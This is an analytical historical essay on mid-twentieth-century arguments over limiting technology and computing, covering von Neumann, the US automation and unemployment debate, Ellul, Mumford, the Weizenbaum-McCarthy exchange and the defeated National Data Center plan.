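- Useful and harmful techniques lie so close together that nobody can "separate the lions from the lambs". Military secrecy kept a subject apart from open science for perhaps five years, and a division between useful and harmful subjects would probably disappear within ten.
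- Because harmful techniques have military uses, countries would have a strong incentive to break a ban, so somebody would have to enforce it worldwide. But if an authority capable of this existed, the world would already have solved its international problems.
- Prohibition is contrary to the whole ethos of the industrial age. People might accept it if the disasters they feared had already happened, but even the recent wars had not disillusioned them enough.

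Von Neumann would have preferred to eliminate war, but he doubted that the desire for peace would last, because the revulsion after the First World War had not survived a serious political crisis twenty years later. The only safeguard he saw left was a long series of "small, correct decisions". He wrote that "for progress there is no cure", and that the only possible safety was relative and depended on intelligent day-to-day judgment. He expected the world to need new political forms and procedures, but thought it unreasonable to ask for a complete recipe in advance. He thought people would need patience, flexibility and intelligence.

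### Was von Neumann a fatalist?

Von Neumann thought that people could not stop technological progress but could still affect what came of it. This was not fatalism in the usual sense, since a fatalist would have no reason to care whether people made good decisions. He was not very optimistic about outcomes either. He wrote that technologies are "always constructive and beneficial, directly or indirectly", but in the next sentence he said that their consequences tend to increase instability. His most hopeful remark was that the human species had been through similar tests before and seemed able to come through "after varying amounts of trouble". Past survival is weak evidence for this, because if the species had failed such a test, nobody would be alive to consider the question.

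Von Neumann argued that prohibition would fail, which many writers simply assumed. His argument about enforcement is the best of the four. A country that suspects its rivals of cheating has good reason to cheat too, whatever anyone's attitude to progress. But he made the task sound harder than it is by demanding an authority of great "scope and perfection". A ban that some countries break can still reduce the danger. Fabius Maximus points out that nuclear weapons have spread less than people expected in the 1950s, although no world government prevented it.

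The argument that science is intertwined is less convincing. It shows that people would struggle to remain ignorant of a dangerous technique, but they can know how to make something and still agree not to make it, or to make only a few. Von Neumann considered only prohibiting invention and development, which he said could hardly be separated from scientific inquiry. He did not discuss inspections, or limits on how many dangerous devices a country could build.

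The argument von Neumann considered most important, about the ethos of the industrial age, is the one closest to an assumption. He found it "hard to imagine" that people would accept a restraint on technology, and his evidence was that industry had recovered quickly even in the places the war had damaged most. The recovery shows that people wanted their factories back, but they might still have agreed to give up one particular technology. The belief may also be partly self-fulfilling, since people who are sure that nobody will accept a restraint are unlikely to propose one. The belief was convenient for von Neumann too, since he had worked on the hydrogen bomb, though that does not make it false.

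At one point von Neumann simply asserted that climate control and similar powers would inevitably be used: "once such possibilities become actual, they will be exploited". He expected people to begin intervening in the climate within a few decades. More than sixty years later, Fabius Maximus observed that scientists were still not close to predicting the effects in enough detail. Von Neumann had warned that most first guesses about the effects of technology are wrong, so this failure would not have surprised him much. But it suggests that he was too quick to treat a technology as practically certain because he could see how it might work.

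He also paid little attention to delay. He dismissed separating harmful subjects from useful ones because the separation would last no more than a decade or so, and he thought only a permanent one would do. Yet at the end of the essay he asked whether people could adjust quickly enough. If the problem is that people adjust too slowly, ten extra years could be very valuable, even if the technology arrives in the end. Good had at least seen in 1959 that a longer transition would help, although he hoped to get it by doing more research.

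Von Neumann's remedy of small, correct decisions was least likely to work against the danger that worried him most. It is a sensible way to deal with many technologies, because people can notice a mistake and correct it. But they must survive the mistake and have time to do so, and von Neumann himself wrote that even a minor invention in nuclear weapons could by then decide a war before the other side could devise a countermeasure.

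## Was automation a threat to workers or a route to abundance?

Most of the Americans who argued about automation between 1952 and 1966 thought it could either threaten workers or bring abundance. They disagreed about whether the economy would provide new work for the people machines replaced, and what the government should do if it did not. Hardly any wanted to stop automation, and some of those who worried most about jobs wanted more of it.

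Technological unemployment is the loss of jobs because machines replace labour faster than new work appears. In 1955 Walter Reuther, the union leader Wiener had written to six years earlier, told a congressional committee about an engine-block line where 41 workers did a job that had once taken 117. If the factory makes as many blocks as before, 76 people have to find other work, but if cheaper engines allow it to sell almost three times as many, it still needs all 117. Even if engine sales do not grow, people who pay less for their cars may spend the savings on other things, which creates work elsewhere. The dispute was about how quickly and reliably new work replaces lost jobs. In *Automation Anxiety* (2013), a history of the debate, Akst recalls that John Maynard Keynes worried in 1930 that new jobs would lag behind for a time.

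### The first alarms

In his novel *Player Piano* (1952), Kurt Vonnegut, who had worked in publicity at General Electric, took abundance for granted but doubted that it would be enough. Machines run American industry, and hardly anyone except managers and engineers has a worthwhile job. One character credits Wiener with foreseeing the change. Most other people can join the army or a public works corps that mends roads. They have houses and appliances, but nobody needs their work. They revolt and smash the machines, but by the end some of them are happily repairing a drinks dispenser.

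Reuther worried more that people would not get the abundance at all. He expected electronic controls to run entire plants and offices one day, and warned of "mass unemployment" if the government did not plan for it. Time's *Automation* reported his testimony and a reply from Benjamin Fairless of U.S. Steel, who said that a 1955 car built with the tools of 1908, at current wages, would cost well over $65,000. Hardly anyone could buy one, he argued, so there would be few jobs in Detroit, the oilfields or the steel mills. This is a good argument that machines had created jobs over half a century, but it was little help to workers who had just lost their jobs on the engine-block line.

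In October 1955 a congressional subcommittee held nine days of hearings on automation, at which Reuther testified with other union leaders, manufacturers and engineers. According to the Joint Committee on the Economic Report's *Automation and Technological Change* (1955), no witness opposed automation. The subcommittee did not expect the new electronics factories to employ everyone machines displaced, because those factories would also be highly automated. It was more hopeful about jobs servicing the factories' products, such as those of television repairmen and garage mechanics. It also pointed out that some goods could not be made without automatic processes, since no worker could place hundreds of thousands of coloured dots on a television tube by hand.

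The subcommittee admitted that a middle-aged worker's skills might become obsolete overnight, and said he had every right to expect help with retraining or moving. It also noted that these changes were happening in good times and that a recession could make them much more painful. A recession came in 1958, and unemployment afterwards stayed higher than it had been in the early 1950s, which made Reuther's warning seem more credible.

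### Michael's "cybernation"

The social scientist Donald Michael thought economists could no longer rely on past experience. In *Cybernation*, Michael (1962) argued that cybernation, his word for automation and computers together, might differ so much in degree from earlier machinery that it differed in kind.

His best argument was that automation changes the product as well as the worker's task. A builder could invent an automatic bricklayer, but it would probably make more sense to design houses without bricks. Electronics firms had automated largely by printing circuits on boards, which eliminated much of the wiring. A job can therefore disappear even if no machine can ever do it, so people who felt safe because their work was too difficult for a machine may have been wrong.

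Michael also explained why managers would want the new systems. A company that did not automate would lose business to one that did, as Butler's professor had said of steam engines, and managers using machines would avoid long coffee breaks and union negotiations. He thought the country needed the systems too, because in twenty years it would have 80 million more people but only 20 percent more workers, so machines would have to supply much of the extra output. He expected that within those twenty years, machines outside the laboratory would match most middle-level employees at original thinking.

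Donald N. Michael was gloomy about the prospects of people who could not work with the machines. According to Marginal Revolution's *Donald N. Michael on our future cybernation* (2014), he expected some of them to have jobs dealing with other people face to face, and the rest to work short hours on government-designed tasks and live on public support. He also considered sending some of the latter group to poorer countries with less automation. The few with a talent for working with computers would train from childhood, as intensively as ballet dancers. This is close to the world of the novel *Player Piano*, though Michael presented it as a forecast.

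Michael's forecast depended on the assumptions that military spending would stay high and that people's attitudes and goals would not change much. The Marxist writer Paul Mattick (1962) noticed that nearly all of Michael's assumptions amounted to a continuation of existing trends. He also observed that machines had always displaced workers and that the workforce had kept growing anyway.

Other readers were more impressed. Berkeley Enterprises (1962) reprinted the pamphlet in its trade magazine, *Computers and Automation*. Dissent's *Cybernation* treated the pamphlet as one of the harshest recent warnings about the future of American society. President Kennedy had just objected to a 25-hour week that electrical workers had won. *Cybernation* argued that he had missed the point, because the question would soon be whether industrial workers had any work at all.

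### The Triple Revolution

James Boggs saw automation firsthand as a Detroit car worker. In *The American Revolution: Pages from a Negro Worker's Notebook* (1963), he argued that industry was producing a growing class of outsiders, many of them young and Black, whom it would never employ. He thought the union demand for full employment was out of date, and that people should be able to live decently whether or not anyone needed their labour.

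Boggs joined a group that made a similar demand the following year. In March 1964 the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964) sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum about three revolutions, in cybernation, weapons and human rights, though it dealt mostly with cybernation. Twenty-six people signed the covering letter, and more added their names later. A university archive's record of the printed pamphlet lists 35 authors. The signatories included the chemist Linus Pauling, the economists Robert Theobald and Robert Heilbroner, the civil rights organiser Bayard Rustin, the publisher of *Scientific American*, a retired brigadier general and two leaders of Students for a Democratic Society. The Swedish economist Gunnar Myrdal signed but said that he did not entirely agree. Michael did not sign, and very few of those who did worked with computers.

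The committee argued that most people in an industrial economy acquire the right to consume by holding a job. Computers and self-regulating machines could now produce almost without limit while using less and less labour, so more people would lose their jobs and with them the income to buy what the machines could make. Factories would then have fewer customers and would lay off more workers. The country would have a permanent class of poor people even though it could easily supply everyone.

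The committee offered several kinds of evidence:

- Output per hour of work had grown by more than 3.5 percent a year since 1960, faster than in the past.
- Official unemployment had not fallen below 5.5 percent in the 1960s. The committee estimated that over 8 million people wanted work, twice the official number, because many had given up looking.
- Of 4.3 million jobs created between 1957 and 1962, private industry had created only about 200,000 through its own efforts.
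- A durable machine could cost as little as a third of a year's wages for the worker it replaced.

The committee mainly demanded that the government give every individual and family "an adequate income as a matter of right". This would replace unemployment insurance and welfare, and free people to spend their time on teaching, learning and other things the market did not reward. For the transition, the committee wanted 100,000 more teachers trained each year, at least $2 billion a year for public works, up to a million cheap homes a year, and higher taxes on excess profits.

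The committee rejected suggestions to slow technological change so that industry could adapt, and called instead for "the encouragement and planned expansion of cybernation". It wanted the government to use its licensing power to regulate the speed and direction of the change, but only to reduce hardship. The signatories were alarmed because they thought American institutions could not distribute the abundance, but they thought people could change those institutions, which gave them hope. They relied on the most extreme claims about what machines could do, since a guaranteed income for everyone was affordable only if machines could produce almost without limit.

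The programme did not fit this argument very well, because if machines would soon do most work, they would presumably build the dams and houses too. Boggs and Theobald made a similar point in a footnote, predicting that machines would take up most new conventional jobs and calling the transitional proposals more suitable for an economy of scarcity. That August, in *Cybernation and Human Rights*, Theobald (1964) wrote that a few people at computers could often control interlocking systems of machines, and that the newest machines could practically repair themselves.

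The White House thanked the committee politely and mentioned that Johnson had asked Congress for a commission on the subject. Some socialists thought the committee had not gone far enough. Monthly Review's *Beyond Automation* (1964) agreed with most of the committee's analysis but argued that capitalism could never separate income from work.

### Simon, Bell and Silberman

Herbert Simon expected machines to become at least as capable as the committee predicted, but he did not expect them to cause mass unemployment. In *The Shape of Automation* (1965) he predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. He called himself a technological radical and an economic conservative.

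He based the second half of this description on the principle of comparative advantage, which the sociologist Daniel Bell explained in The New York Review of Books in November 1965. Suppose a computer does arithmetic a thousand times as fast as a bookkeeper but takes dictation only a hundred times as fast as a stenographer. An hour of computer time then saves a thousand hours of human work on arithmetic but only a hundred on dictation. A firm that pays for computer time will use it for arithmetic first. It will employ fewer bookkeepers and more stenographers, even though the computer is faster at both jobs.

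This reasoning is sound as long as computer time is expensive. If computer time becomes cheap enough for a firm to use it for everything, a stenographer can keep her job only by charging less than the machine costs, which may not be enough to live on. Wiener had said the same about people who compete with slave labour. Comparative advantage is a good reason to expect that people will still have work, but it does not guarantee a decent wage.

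Simon also thought the committee was worrying about the wrong thing. Akst describes Simon's argument with Heilbroner over this. Simon had forecast an average family income of $28,000, in 1966 dollars, soon after the year 2000. Heilbroner doubted that people could keep finding ways to spend their growing incomes, and asked whether the economy was to become "a collective vomitorium". Simon replied that the next generation's problems would be those of scarcity, "not of intolerable abundance", and that people should worry instead about population, poverty and the bomb.

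Bell himself objected that the forecasts lacked evidence. If machines were suddenly replacing people throughout the economy, output per hour of work should have been rising much faster than before, and he found no such acceleration. He thought Michael and the committee had mistaken changes in a few industries for a change in the whole economy. A government survey covered ten federal agencies where new data-processing machines had affected 1,325,000 employees. Over three years, only 1,600 of them had lost their positions, and 2 percent of those, or about 32 people, had lost their jobs altogether.

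The survey is good evidence against sudden mass dismissals, but it would have missed jobs that disappeared gradually. If an agency stops replacing clerks who retire, it dismisses nobody, but a school-leaver who would have become a clerk has to look elsewhere. The committee was especially worried about teenagers, whose unemployment rate it put at about 15 percent. Bell could answer that overall demand for government workers had held steady, so in this case there were probably still jobs for teenagers.

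Charles Silberman of *Fortune* looked into what factories were doing and reported in 1965 that no major American product was yet made by a fully automated process. He thought writers on automation often confused what was technically possible with what companies had installed. His colleague Burck had dismissed the fear of unemployment in the same magazine the year before. Silberman's finding is a strong objection to claims that the automation revolution had already arrived, but a much weaker one to Michael, who was looking twenty years ahead.

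### The Commission's answer

Congress created the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress in August 1964. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books wrote that the commission's task was to "exorcise the specter of technological unemployment", and noted that only two of its fourteen members were economists. The members included Reuther, Bell, and Thomas Watson of IBM, who dissociated himself from any recommendation involving computers because his company sold them.

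*Technology and the American Economy* (1966), the report of the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress, used official figures to show that output per hour in the private economy had grown by about 2 percent a year before 1947 and 3.2 percent a year from then until 1965. Outside farming, the change was smaller, from 2 percent to 2.5. Output per hour doubles in 36 years at 2 percent a year, and in about 24 years at 3 percent. The commission thought this was fast enough to explain why people felt that everything was changing, but it saw no sharp break.

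They blamed unemployment on slow growth in demand. The number of jobs falls if output grows more slowly than output per hour, unless people work shorter hours. The economy must also grow enough to employ new workers. The Commission's figures for output and unemployment fit this explanation well:

| Period | Growth of output per year | Unemployment rate at the end of the period |
| --- | --- | --- |
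| 1947–53 | 5.2% | 2.9% |
| 1953–60 | 2.4% | 5.6% |
| 1960–65 | 4.6% | 4.1% |

The members calculated that an extra 0.4 percentage points of growth a year would have prevented the rise in unemployment between 1953 and 1960. Taxes fell in 1964, growth continued, and unemployment was 4.0 percent by the time the members finished their report. They concluded that technology "eliminates jobs, not work".

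They also answered the committee's claim that machines were becoming too skilled for many people to compete with. They compared the labour market to a queue in which employers start with the applicants they like best. When demand is weak, employers never reach the people with the least schooling, even if those people could do the work. In 1965 unemployment fell from 7.6 to 5.9 percent among workers with eight years of schooling or less, but only from 1.5 to 1.4 percent among college graduates. If machines had made the less-schooled workers unemployable, a tax cut should not have helped them so much.

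The Commission did see dangers for workers. It reported that farm employment had fallen from 8.2 million to 4.8 million between 1947 and 1964, and that many of those who left had "exchanged rural poverty for an urban ghetto". Unemployment among nonwhite workers was 9.8 percent in 1964, about twice the rate for white workers. The labour force was also about to grow much faster, by 1.9 percent a year. With output per hour rising by 2.8 percent a year and hours falling slightly, output would have to grow by more than 4 percent a year just to keep unemployment where it was. The Commission admitted that the American economy had seldom sustained growth above 3.5 percent.

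They recommended enough spending or tax cuts to reduce unemployment to 3.5 percent by the start of 1967. They wanted the government to act as employer of last resort for people whom employers still passed over, starting with $2 billion for 500,000 public service jobs. They also recommended fourteen years of free education, a national computer system to match workers with jobs, and help for families who had to move.

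They wanted a minimum family income for people who could not work or earn enough. They asked Congress to study a negative income tax, in which the government pays people whose income is below a certain level. At the time, a family of five paid no tax whether it earned $500 or $3,500, and welfare usually took away a dollar for every dollar a family earned. Under a negative income tax, payments would fall by less than a dollar for each dollar earned, so families would still gain by working.

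The Commission and the committee both favored some form of guaranteed income, although they disagreed about nearly all the reasons for it. The committee wanted it because it thought jobs were disappearing. The Commission thought nearly everyone should earn a living and wanted to, and that a richer country could afford to look after the rest. Its members wrote, "Our concern here is for economic progress, not fear of technological change."

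Howard Bowen, the chairman, wrote in his introduction that nobody should think of deliberately slowing technology down. Reuther and four other members accepted the report but regretted that it lacked urgency, while two industrialists complained that it said too little about the good technology had done. In 1966 Reuther was still asking the government to plan for automation, as he had been since at least 1955.

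### Which predictions failed?

The committee's short-term predictions soon proved wrong. It had expected no significant growth in private employment outside services and called promises of jobs for Black workers a cruel hoax. Total employment rose by 1.8 million between 1964 and 1965, and the Commission found that Black and unskilled workers had gained more than their share from the recovery.

Some of the cheerful predictions were also wrong. Simon had expected machines to be able to do all human work by 1985, and Michael had expected them to be capable of original thinking by the early 1980s. The $28,000 that Simon predicted for the average family would have been more than $200,000 in 2013 dollars, according to Akst, far more than the average family earned. But Simon was right that people would find things to buy. The sociologist David Riesman had suggested that the middle classes were losing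 their "zest for possessions", and in 1967 the futurist Herman Kahn predicted a four-day week with thirteen weeks of holiday.

The fall in unemployment is an imperfect test of the committee's theory, because the Vietnam War was also increasing demand. The committee had already argued that military and space spending was hiding the problem, and estimated that this spending directly employed 6 to 8 million people. Bell pointed out in response that West Germany, France, Japan and several other countries had enjoyed full employment for ten years without a war, while also using modern machinery.

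The unemployment rate also leaves out people who have stopped looking for work, as the committee complained. Akst reports that the share of American men outside the labour force tripled between 1960 and 2009, to 18 percent, and that the median earnings of men aged 25 to 64 fell by 28 percent after inflation between 1969 and 2009. Among those who had not finished high school, earnings fell by 66 percent. Early retirement explains part of the rise in men outside the labour force, and economists blame both trade and technology for the lost jobs. The figures therefore suggest, without proving the committee right, that a country can avoid mass unemployment while many of its less educated workers do badly for decades.

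Productivity figures for 1947 to 1965 also couldn't be used to learn much about machines that hardly anyone had installed yet. The federal government, the largest customer for computers, was using only 524 of them when Michael wrote. The Commission had studied only the next ten years, as Congress had asked, and Bowen wrote that the Commission had not tried to deal with the distant future.

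## Who wanted limits on computing, and on what grounds?

Hardly anyone who asked for limits on computing wanted to do without computers. Joseph Weizenbaum thought nobody should write certain programs, even if they worked. The lawyers and engineers who argued over government data banks wanted rules for machines they expected to be useful. David Parnas opposed one missile-defence system because he believed nobody could make its software trustworthy. Jacques Ellul and Lewis Mumford criticized technology as a whole, but even they did not ask people to give it up.

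### Technology as a system

Ellul published *La Technique* in 1954, and the English translation, *The Technological Society*, appeared in 1964. By "technique" he meant any rationally developed method that was the most efficient of its time, whether or not it used a machine. An assembly line is a technique in this sense, and so are a personality test and a propaganda campaign. Ellul claimed that technique had become autonomous, meaning that it developed by its own logic and that politics, economics and morality had to adapt to it.

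Ellul argued that once people have measured two methods and found one more efficient, they no longer really choose between them, because anyone who keeps the less efficient method will fall behind. He also argued that each technique causes difficulties that only more techniques can deal with, as when a crowded city needs traffic control, and that thousands of people make small improvements that nobody plans as a whole. He quoted the French politician Jacques Soustelle, who said of the atomic bomb that since it was possible, it was necessary.

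Ellul's argument is strongest where people compete, but there it adds little to what Butler's professor had said about steam engines. It is weaker elsewhere, because a method is efficient only for some purpose. The farm that grows the most food per worker may not grow the most per acre, and somebody has to decide which matters. Ellul could have replied that people stop asking about purposes once they have something to measure. They often do, but they can break that habit.

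In a foreword to the American edition of *The Technological Society*, Ellul denied being a fatalist and listed three things that could prove his forecast wrong. A general war might destroy the technological society, God might intervene, or enough people might see the threat to their freedom and change the course of events. He proposed no reforms and named no machines to abolish. But he was scathing about scientists who looked forward to the year 2000, when electronic banks would supposedly send knowledge directly into the human nervous system. He objected that they had not explained how society would cope with automation and unemployment in the meantime, which he thought only a worldwide dictatorship could manage.

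Mumford thought people had more choice. In "Authoritarian and Democratic Technics" (1964) he argued that two kinds of technology had existed side by side since the late Stone Age. Democratic technics were small in scale, and the farmers and craftsmen who used them also directed them. Authoritarian technics began with kings who organised armies of labourers to build pyramids. These technics were immensely powerful but unstable because everything depended on central control. Mumford called the inventors of nuclear bombs, space rockets and computers "the pyramid builders of our own age".

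Mumford also tried to explain why democratic countries accepted such a system. Unlike the pharaohs, its managers shared out the proceeds. He called this a "magnificent bribe", in which people could have food, housing, entertainment and medical care as long as they wanted nothing the system did not supply. He admitted that the system had produced many admirable goods, and he did not blame any particular discovery or electronic invention. He wanted to cut the system back until people could intervene in it again, even if that meant having fewer goods.

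Mumford's two kinds are hard to tell apart in practice. A medieval lord could force his tenants to use his small local mill, and people can use a huge telephone network to organise against their government. His essay gives little help in deciding which kind a particular computer is. He was much more specific when he opposed the Vietnam War. Technology and Society's *Speaking Out against Socially Destructive Technologies* (2017) describes his open letter of March 1965, in which he told President Johnson that the president's course could end only in nuclear catastrophe.

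### What Weizenbaum objected to

Weizenbaum's *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) grew out of ELIZA, a program he had written ten years earlier. It imitated a psychotherapist by fitting the user's words into stock questions such as "Do you enjoy being X?" According to Rehak's *AI Narrative Breakdown* (2025), Weizenbaum wanted to show how easy it was to simulate understanding, and he was astonished that people credited the program with empathy. His secretary, who had watched him work on it for months, asked him to leave the room while she talked to it. The psychiatrist Kenneth Colby and his colleagues had written a similar program and suggested that a computer system might one day handle several hundred patients an hour.

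Weizenbaum's objection was that a computer's intelligence, however great, would always be alien to certain human concerns. He wrote that he saw no way to set an upper bound on the intelligence a computer could, in principle, attain. But he argued that people learn what they know by having a body, growing up in a family and expecting to die, and that a computer would learn in some other way.

The Social Science Research Council's *Computer Power and Human Reason*, a short summary of Joseph Weizenbaum's book of that name, singles out his distinction between deciding and choosing. Deciding is calculation, so it can be programmed. Choosing takes judgment, which can include compassion and other things that can't be put into numbers. For instance, a program can decide which of two borrowers is less likely to default if someone specifies what to count, but a person has to choose whether the bank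 should lend to the riskier one because her family will otherwise lose its home.

But people often choose badly. A judge may be prejudiced or tired, and a fixed rule might treat defendants more fairly. In *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, the Stanford computer scientist Bruce Buchanan (1976) pointed out that anyone who took Weizenbaum's view to extremes would have to prefer the worst human decision makers to the best programs. He added that treating people as less than whole persons can be good. In an election, for example, officials should not know whose vote they are counting.

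Weizenbaum had a better argument about responsibility. Large programs are often written by many people over many years, and eventually nobody understands how they reach their results. Managers who rely on them can then say that the computer decided. Weizenbaum's most striking example was the secret American bombing of Cambodia, when officials had Pentagon computers turn true reports of air strikes into false ones. Admiral Thomas Moorer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, later regretted that officials had become "slaves to these damned computers". He was blaming the computers for a deception that officials had arranged.

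### A conservative invention

Weizenbaum thought computers had mostly prevented society from changing, while most writers on automation took for granted that computers would transform it. Governments, banks and armies had faced more and more paperwork after the Second World War, and people commonly said that the computer had arrived just in time to save them. Weizenbaum agreed, but he did not think this was entirely good, because he believed that without computers these institutions might have had to break themselves up or find a different way to do their work.

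Weizenbaum had worked on an early computer banking system before he joined MIT. In an interview with the MIT student newspaper, *Weizenbaum examines computers and society* (ben-Aaron, 1985), he said that banks had bought computers to process a rapidly growing number of cheques. Without computers, he said, they might have had to decentralise, which would have been a social invention instead of a technical one.

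Weizenbaum's claim is almost the reverse of what the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution expected in 1964, when it thought computers would make the link between jobs and incomes impossible to maintain. His claim is original but difficult to test. A bank without computers might have decentralised, or it might simply have hired more clerks and charged its customers for them. Keeping an institution going is also not obviously bad, since some institutions deserve to survive. Still, his example shows that a technology can prevent a reform without anybody deciding against it.

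In a passage quoted in Rough Type's *Eliza's world*, Weizenbaum wrote that once an institution has built a computer into enough of its activities, it can no longer remove the computer without "fatally impairing the whole structure". He admitted that this was nearly a tautology, but thought it worth stating because it meant that installing a computer might be an irreversible commitment, which people should consider beforehand.

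Weizenbaum insisted that people could consider limits on computing. He called belief in technological inevitability "a powerful tranquilizer of the conscience", because it relieved everyone who held it of responsibility. On this he differed sharply from von Neumann and from Ellul, whose work he knew, and was closer to Mumford. Loeb (2021), in *The Lamp and the Lighthouse*, draws on Weizenbaum and Mumford's letters and says that Weizenbaum wanted people to ask whether computers should do certain things, not whether they could.

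### The two kinds of application

In his last chapter, Weizenbaum described two kinds of computer application that he thought people should avoid, or at least approach with great caution. He called the first kind obscene because the mere thought of them ought to disgust any civilised person. His example was a proposal to connect an animal's visual system and brain to a computer. He also included any project that would replace a person with a computer in work that required respect, understanding and love. He therefore rejected Colby's computer psychotherapist as immoral, whether or not it was feasible.

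The second kind is applications that can easily be seen to have "irreversible and not entirely foreseeable side effects". Weizenbaum thought people should drop such a project unless it met a pressing human need that they could not readily meet another way. This is much more moderate than banning everything with unknown effects, and it resembles what people later called the precautionary principle.

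Weizenbaum's example of the second kind was automatic speech recognition, which the US Defense Department was then funding. He expected it to be so expensive that only governments and a few very large companies could afford it. He could think of no pressing human problem it would solve, but it would make telephone calls much easier to monitor. He suggested that governments in many countries listened to few calls perhaps only because listening took so many people.

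He was wrong about the cost, since speech recognition eventually became cheap enough to put in a telephone. He was also wrong that it had few good uses, because it helps people who cannot type or see a screen. But his point about surveillance does not depend on either mistake. If a shortage of labour protects people's privacy, then a machine that saves labour removes that protection, and removes it faster if the machine is cheap.

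Weizenbaum's first category has held up less well. People have felt disgust at dissection and organ transplants, which later saved many lives, so disgust is a poor guide to what is wrong. Brain implants that help paralysed people move a cursor or a robotic arm rest partly on experiments that joined animals' brains to computers. Wiener had spent years on artificial senses for disabled people and saw nothing obscene in connecting a person to a machine. Stephen Downes makes a similar judgment in a short comment, finding Weizenbaum's case for moral limits on science eloquent but his two criteria weaker.

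Buchanan objected to the second category too. He thought that almost any research interesting enough to be useful in the next century would have unforeseeable side effects. He was right, but he overlooked Weizenbaum's condition about pressing needs, which would let most research on energy or medicine continue. A more serious problem is that Weizenbaum did not say who should judge whether a need is pressing. He told readers that the criteria were his own and that they should listen to their own consciences. Buchanan replied that since we do not know what another person's conscience tells him, we do not necessarily feel safer "knowing it has been consulted".

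### McCarthy's review

John McCarthy, who had helped found artificial intelligence and ran Stanford's AI laboratory, titled his review "An Unreasonable Book". He called the book moralistic and incoherent, and said it used computers to support the view of Mumford, Ellul and the historian Theodore Roszak that science had led people to an immoral view of the world. He thought computer psychotherapy would be moral if it cured people. He worried more about vague but vehement moralising, which he thought invited authoritarian abuse.

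McCarthy circulated a draft of his review before publishing it, and he and Weizenbaum argued about it in April 1976. In *A Response to John McCarthy*, Weizenbaum (1976) complained that McCarthy had got his main points wrong. McCarthy had attributed to him the view that computers could not reason as powerfully as people, and Weizenbaum quoted the page on which he had refused to set any such limit. He also denied having said that science was wrong. He had said that science, religion or any other system gives an impoverished view of the world when people treat it as the only legitimate one. Nor did he accept that it was anti-technological to count the harms of technology and look for ways to reduce them.

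McCarthy answered two days later in *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate* (1976). He agreed to omit or rewrite a remark that Weizenbaum's book owed much to the political New Left, and to reword one that connected it with academic politics at MIT. Weizenbaum had also asked whether McCarthy had used science to find out who his father was. In response, McCarthy replaced his claim that science was the main source of knowledge with the narrower claim that it was the main reliable source of general knowledge, but admitted that he was not satisfied with this version either.

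But McCarthy also asked how "a poor AI graduate student" could be sure of not committing an obscenity, and why one group's research on language was acceptable and another's was not. These questions were hard to answer from the book. McCarthy believed that activists were trying to gain the power to decide which scientific work could go ahead, and he thought a word like "obscene" would help them. He also argued that when someone gives a computer wrong assumptions and gets wrong answers, people should criticise the assumptions, not rationality.

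McCarthy rejected the argument that computers could never understand people because computers have not lived human lives. He pointed out that people who cannot see, hear or speak still develop a view of the world much like everyone else's. This shows that a mind can develop such a view without some of the usual experience, but not that it could do so without nearly all of it, since deaf and blind people have human bodies and grow up among other people.

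### How far apart were they?

The dispute about psychotherapy is the most useful part of the exchange, because Weizenbaum and McCarthy came closer to agreement there than either noticed. Weizenbaum wrote that lobotomy also "cures" some mental disorders, but terribly harms the patient. McCarthy replied that an operation that destroys part of someone's personality is not a cure. So both thought a treatment had to leave the patient a whole person. McCarthy even said work on a computer psychotherapist was premature until people understood the mind better.

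Weizenbaum and McCarthy still disagreed about harm to people who were not patients. Weizenbaum feared that if machines gave psychotherapy, everyone would come to see people as objects that a mechanism could repair, and he thought the harm to human culture would be too great to accept. McCarthy proposed to test computer therapy as doctors test other treatments, for its efficacy and side effects. But a medical trial compares treated patients with untreated ones, so it would not detect the change Weizenbaum feared, because both groups live in the society that would change. He had little evidence that this change would happen, though, beyond the reactions to ELIZA.

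McCarthy was right that Weizenbaum's standard of obscenity was too vague for anyone to apply, but Weizenbaum rightly objected that McCarthy had often answered cruder arguments than those in his book. McCarthy also did not address the book's best parts. His proposed topics for a public debate included obscenity, compulsive programmers and whether science had become a slow-acting poison, but not irreversible effects or computers preserving old institutions.

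Other readers were more generous. The geneticist Joshua Lederberg (1976), who worked with AI researchers at Stanford, called the book a mosaic of well-reasoned analysis and passionate pleading. At MIT, Kuipers (1976), in *Some thoughts on Joe Weizenbaum's book*, thought shrill accusations obscured some important concerns, and wrote down the good points that Weizenbaum had often made poorly. Lederberg revised his review, partly, it seems, because of Weizenbaum's comments. That September, Weizenbaum wrote to Buchanan that McCarthy seemed disinclined to modify his own review, adding that he would say "correct" rather than "modify". The two were still arguing ten years later, when McCarthy (1986), in *Reply to Weizenbaum*, said he had already discussed these views "at more than sufficient length".

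Weizenbaum came to put his question more broadly. Roughly Daily's *on the one hand the computer makes it possible in principle* (2023) reprints a 1978 list in which he asked what limits the public, as well as scientists and engineers, ought to impose on the use of computing in human affairs. His wording at least suggests that the decision should not rest with each scientist's conscience.

McCarthy had already proposed some limits in *Scientific American* in 1966, when he suggested a bill of rights for the age of computer files. People would be able to read their own files and challenge the contents, and the system would record each time someone consulted a file. He was willing to restrict what people did with computers, provided the restrictions were clear rules and applied to uses rather than research.

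### The fight over a National Data Center

McCarthy made his proposal during a public argument about government records. In 1965 a committee of social scientists under the Yale economist Richard Ruggles recommended that the US government set up a Federal Data Center to preserve federal agencies' data and make it available for research. The agencies held about 100 million punched cards and 30,000 computer tapes of useful data, but each stored its data differently. An economist studying how schooling affected earnings might need facts about the same people from two or three agencies.

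The plan's supporters distinguished a statistical system from an intelligence system. A statistical system produces facts about groups, such as the average income of carpenters in Ohio, while an intelligence system produces facts about a particular carpenter. Edgar Dunn, who reviewed the plan for the Bureau of the Budget, stressed that the centre would be purely statistical.

The distinction is real, but it describes the computer's output. To match a person's tax and census records, the centre would have to keep an identifier, such as a Social Security number. Anyone who could run a different program on the same tapes could then assemble a file on an individual, so the public would have to trust every future government to run only the right programs.

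Representative Cornelius Gallagher of New Jersey held hearings on the plan in July 1966. He feared a "Computerized Man" who would be "stripped of his individuality and privacy". The officials had given little thought to privacy and could not tell him in any detail how they would protect people's records. A Senate inquiry followed. In 1968 a House committee reported that nobody should go ahead with the data bank until the government had fully explored the privacy problem and could guarantee protection, and the government never built it.

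This is one of the few cases in which early critics of computing stopped a project, and it was still a proposal at the time. They stopped the centre but not the collection of data. Paul Baran, a RAND Corporation engineer who had helped to invent the modern design for computer networks, warned at the hearings that agencies and companies would connect their separate computers for convenience, creating much the same thing as a central data bank without anyone having voted for it.

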